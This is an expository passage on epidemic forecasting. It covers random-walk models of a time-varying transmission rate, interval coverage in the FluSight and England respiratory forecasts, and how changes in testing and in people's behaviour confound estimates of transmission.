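If nobody knows how transmission will change, a modeller can let it wander. Cazelles, Champagne and Dureau (2018), in *Accounting for non-stationarity in epidemiology by embedding time-varying parameters in stochastic models*, treat the logarithm of β as a continuous random walk:

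d log β(t) = σ dB(t)

Here dB is a random increment with mean zero, and σ sets how fast β can change. The logarithm keeps β positive. The fitting method runs many simulated epidemics and gives more weight to those that match the reported cases. It estimates σ together with the path of β.

In one test, Cazelles and colleagues simulated an epidemic in which β followed two overlapping cycles. They compared the random-walk model of β with the true two-cycle model and with a wrong model that allowed only a yearly cycle.

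| Assumed form of β | Typical error in cases | Typical error in β | Average width of 50% interval for β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cycles (true form) | 4.80 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| One yearly cycle | 5.21 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Random walk | 4.83 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The wrong model's error in β was five times the true model's, yet it fitted the cases only 9% worse and its interval for β was just as narrow. The random walk estimated β much more accurately than the wrong model and gave wider intervals. As in the simulated epidemics described earlier, a good fit to case counts is weak evidence that the transmission rate is right.

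These results are reconstructions, in which the estimate of β on any day also draws on later cases. A forecaster at the end of the record has no later cases, and the random walk gives no clue to whether β will rise or fall next. Its value for forecasting lies in showing how quickly the uncertainty grows. Suppose β is 0.3 per day and typically moves by 10% in a week. If the number of susceptible people hardly changes, the standard deviation of log I due to later movement in β is approximately

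0.3 × σ × √(h³/3)

With σ = 0.10/√7, this is 0.12 after one week and 0.97 after four. A typical deviation is about 13% at one week and a factor of 2.6 at four weeks, even if the forecaster knows today's transmission rate exactly. The variance grows with the cube of the horizon, as it does for the wandering rate in the running example.

### Coverage in the influenza and Covid-19 forecasts

A forecast hub collects predictions from many teams in a common format and combines them into an ensemble. FluSight, the influenza hub run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, began in 2013–14 and has operated every season since except 2020–21, according to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*.

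In 2021–22 the FluSight teams began to forecast hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports coverage, which is how often the outcomes for states and territories fell inside the ensemble's 95% intervals. Coverage tended to decline at longer horizons and when admissions were changing rapidly. The table gives the week with the lowest coverage in each season.

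| Season | Lowest weekly coverage, 1 week ahead | Lowest weekly coverage, 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 75% | 62% |
| 2022–23 | 29% | 15% |

The worst one-week result in 2022–23 was for the week of 21 November. A national surge makes forecasts for many states fail together, so one bad week provides less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. These minimum values are also a poor guide to a typical week, and in the best weeks the ensemble's coverage was 100%.

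*Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* reports coverage for the two following seasons with all horizons combined. The ensemble's 90% intervals contained 86% of outcomes in 2023–24 and 76% in 2024–25, while its 50% intervals contained 50% in both seasons. If the errors in 2024–25 had been normally distributed and all larger than expected by the same proportion, 76% coverage of the 90% intervals would imply only 37% coverage of the 50% intervals. The actual coverage suggests that most forecasts were about as accurate as expected but a minority missed badly, as sudden changes in growth would cause. Intervals that were too wide at one horizon and too narrow at another could also contribute to this pattern.

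The ensemble's total weighted interval score, a measure of error for probability forecasts, was 2.8 times as high in 2024–25 as in 2023–24. The score rises with the number of admissions, so this increase does not mean that the forecasting methods became 2.8 times worse. The score of Influpaint, the new model in the same paper, also rose, by a factor of 2.4. Influpaint beat the ensemble in both seasons, but the researchers produced its forecasts afterwards and chose the best configuration, so the comparison favours it.

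Forecasts in England also did worse when a surge came early. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* covers official forecasts up to 14 days ahead for several diseases, including influenza and Covid-19. Their 90% intervals often contained close to 90% of the observed values. For influenza, coverage was usually above 90%, but it dropped in mid-November when admissions rose earlier than expected. A season-long average would hide this drop, which came when hospitals most needed a warning.

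### Drift, reporting and reactions to the forecast

Forecasts may fail at a turning point because transmission changed, but the same errors can have other causes, such as a change in testing. Reported cases are the number of infections multiplied by the share that testing detects. If that share grows by 2% per day, the daily growth rate of reported cases rises by about 2 percentage points, as it could if transmission had increased.

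This was a serious problem in Greece, where weekly tests rose from 7,000 in March and April 2020 to 130,000 in September and October. If detection had risen in proportion, it would have added about 1.6% per day to the growth of reported cases over six months. Kioutsioukis and Stilianakis therefore fitted their model to deaths, which depend less on testing. But deaths follow infections by weeks, so a change in transmission shows up late in death counts.

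The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began with forecasts of deaths in April 2020 and added forecasts of cases that July. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* explains that the hub added cases partly because they give earlier notice of a change in infections. An error in a case forecast can come from a change in the epidemic or in testing.

Even with perfect reporting, case counts alone are not enough to determine why transmission changed. Cazelles and colleagues point out that the rate of new infections depends on β multiplied by terms for social distancing and other behaviour. Halving β therefore has the same effect on the number of cases as halving people's contacts. The estimated path of β combines changes in the virus, people's behaviour and any immunity that the model leaves out.

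People may also react to the forecast itself. If a predicted surge persuades them to stay at home, fewer fall ill and the forecast looks too high, although it might have been accurate had nobody acted on it. Weather forecasters do not have this problem because their forecasts do not change the weather. Epidemiologists can check for changes in testing by comparing cases with deaths or hospital admissions, but they cannot observe how many people would have fallen ill if nobody had seen the forecast.
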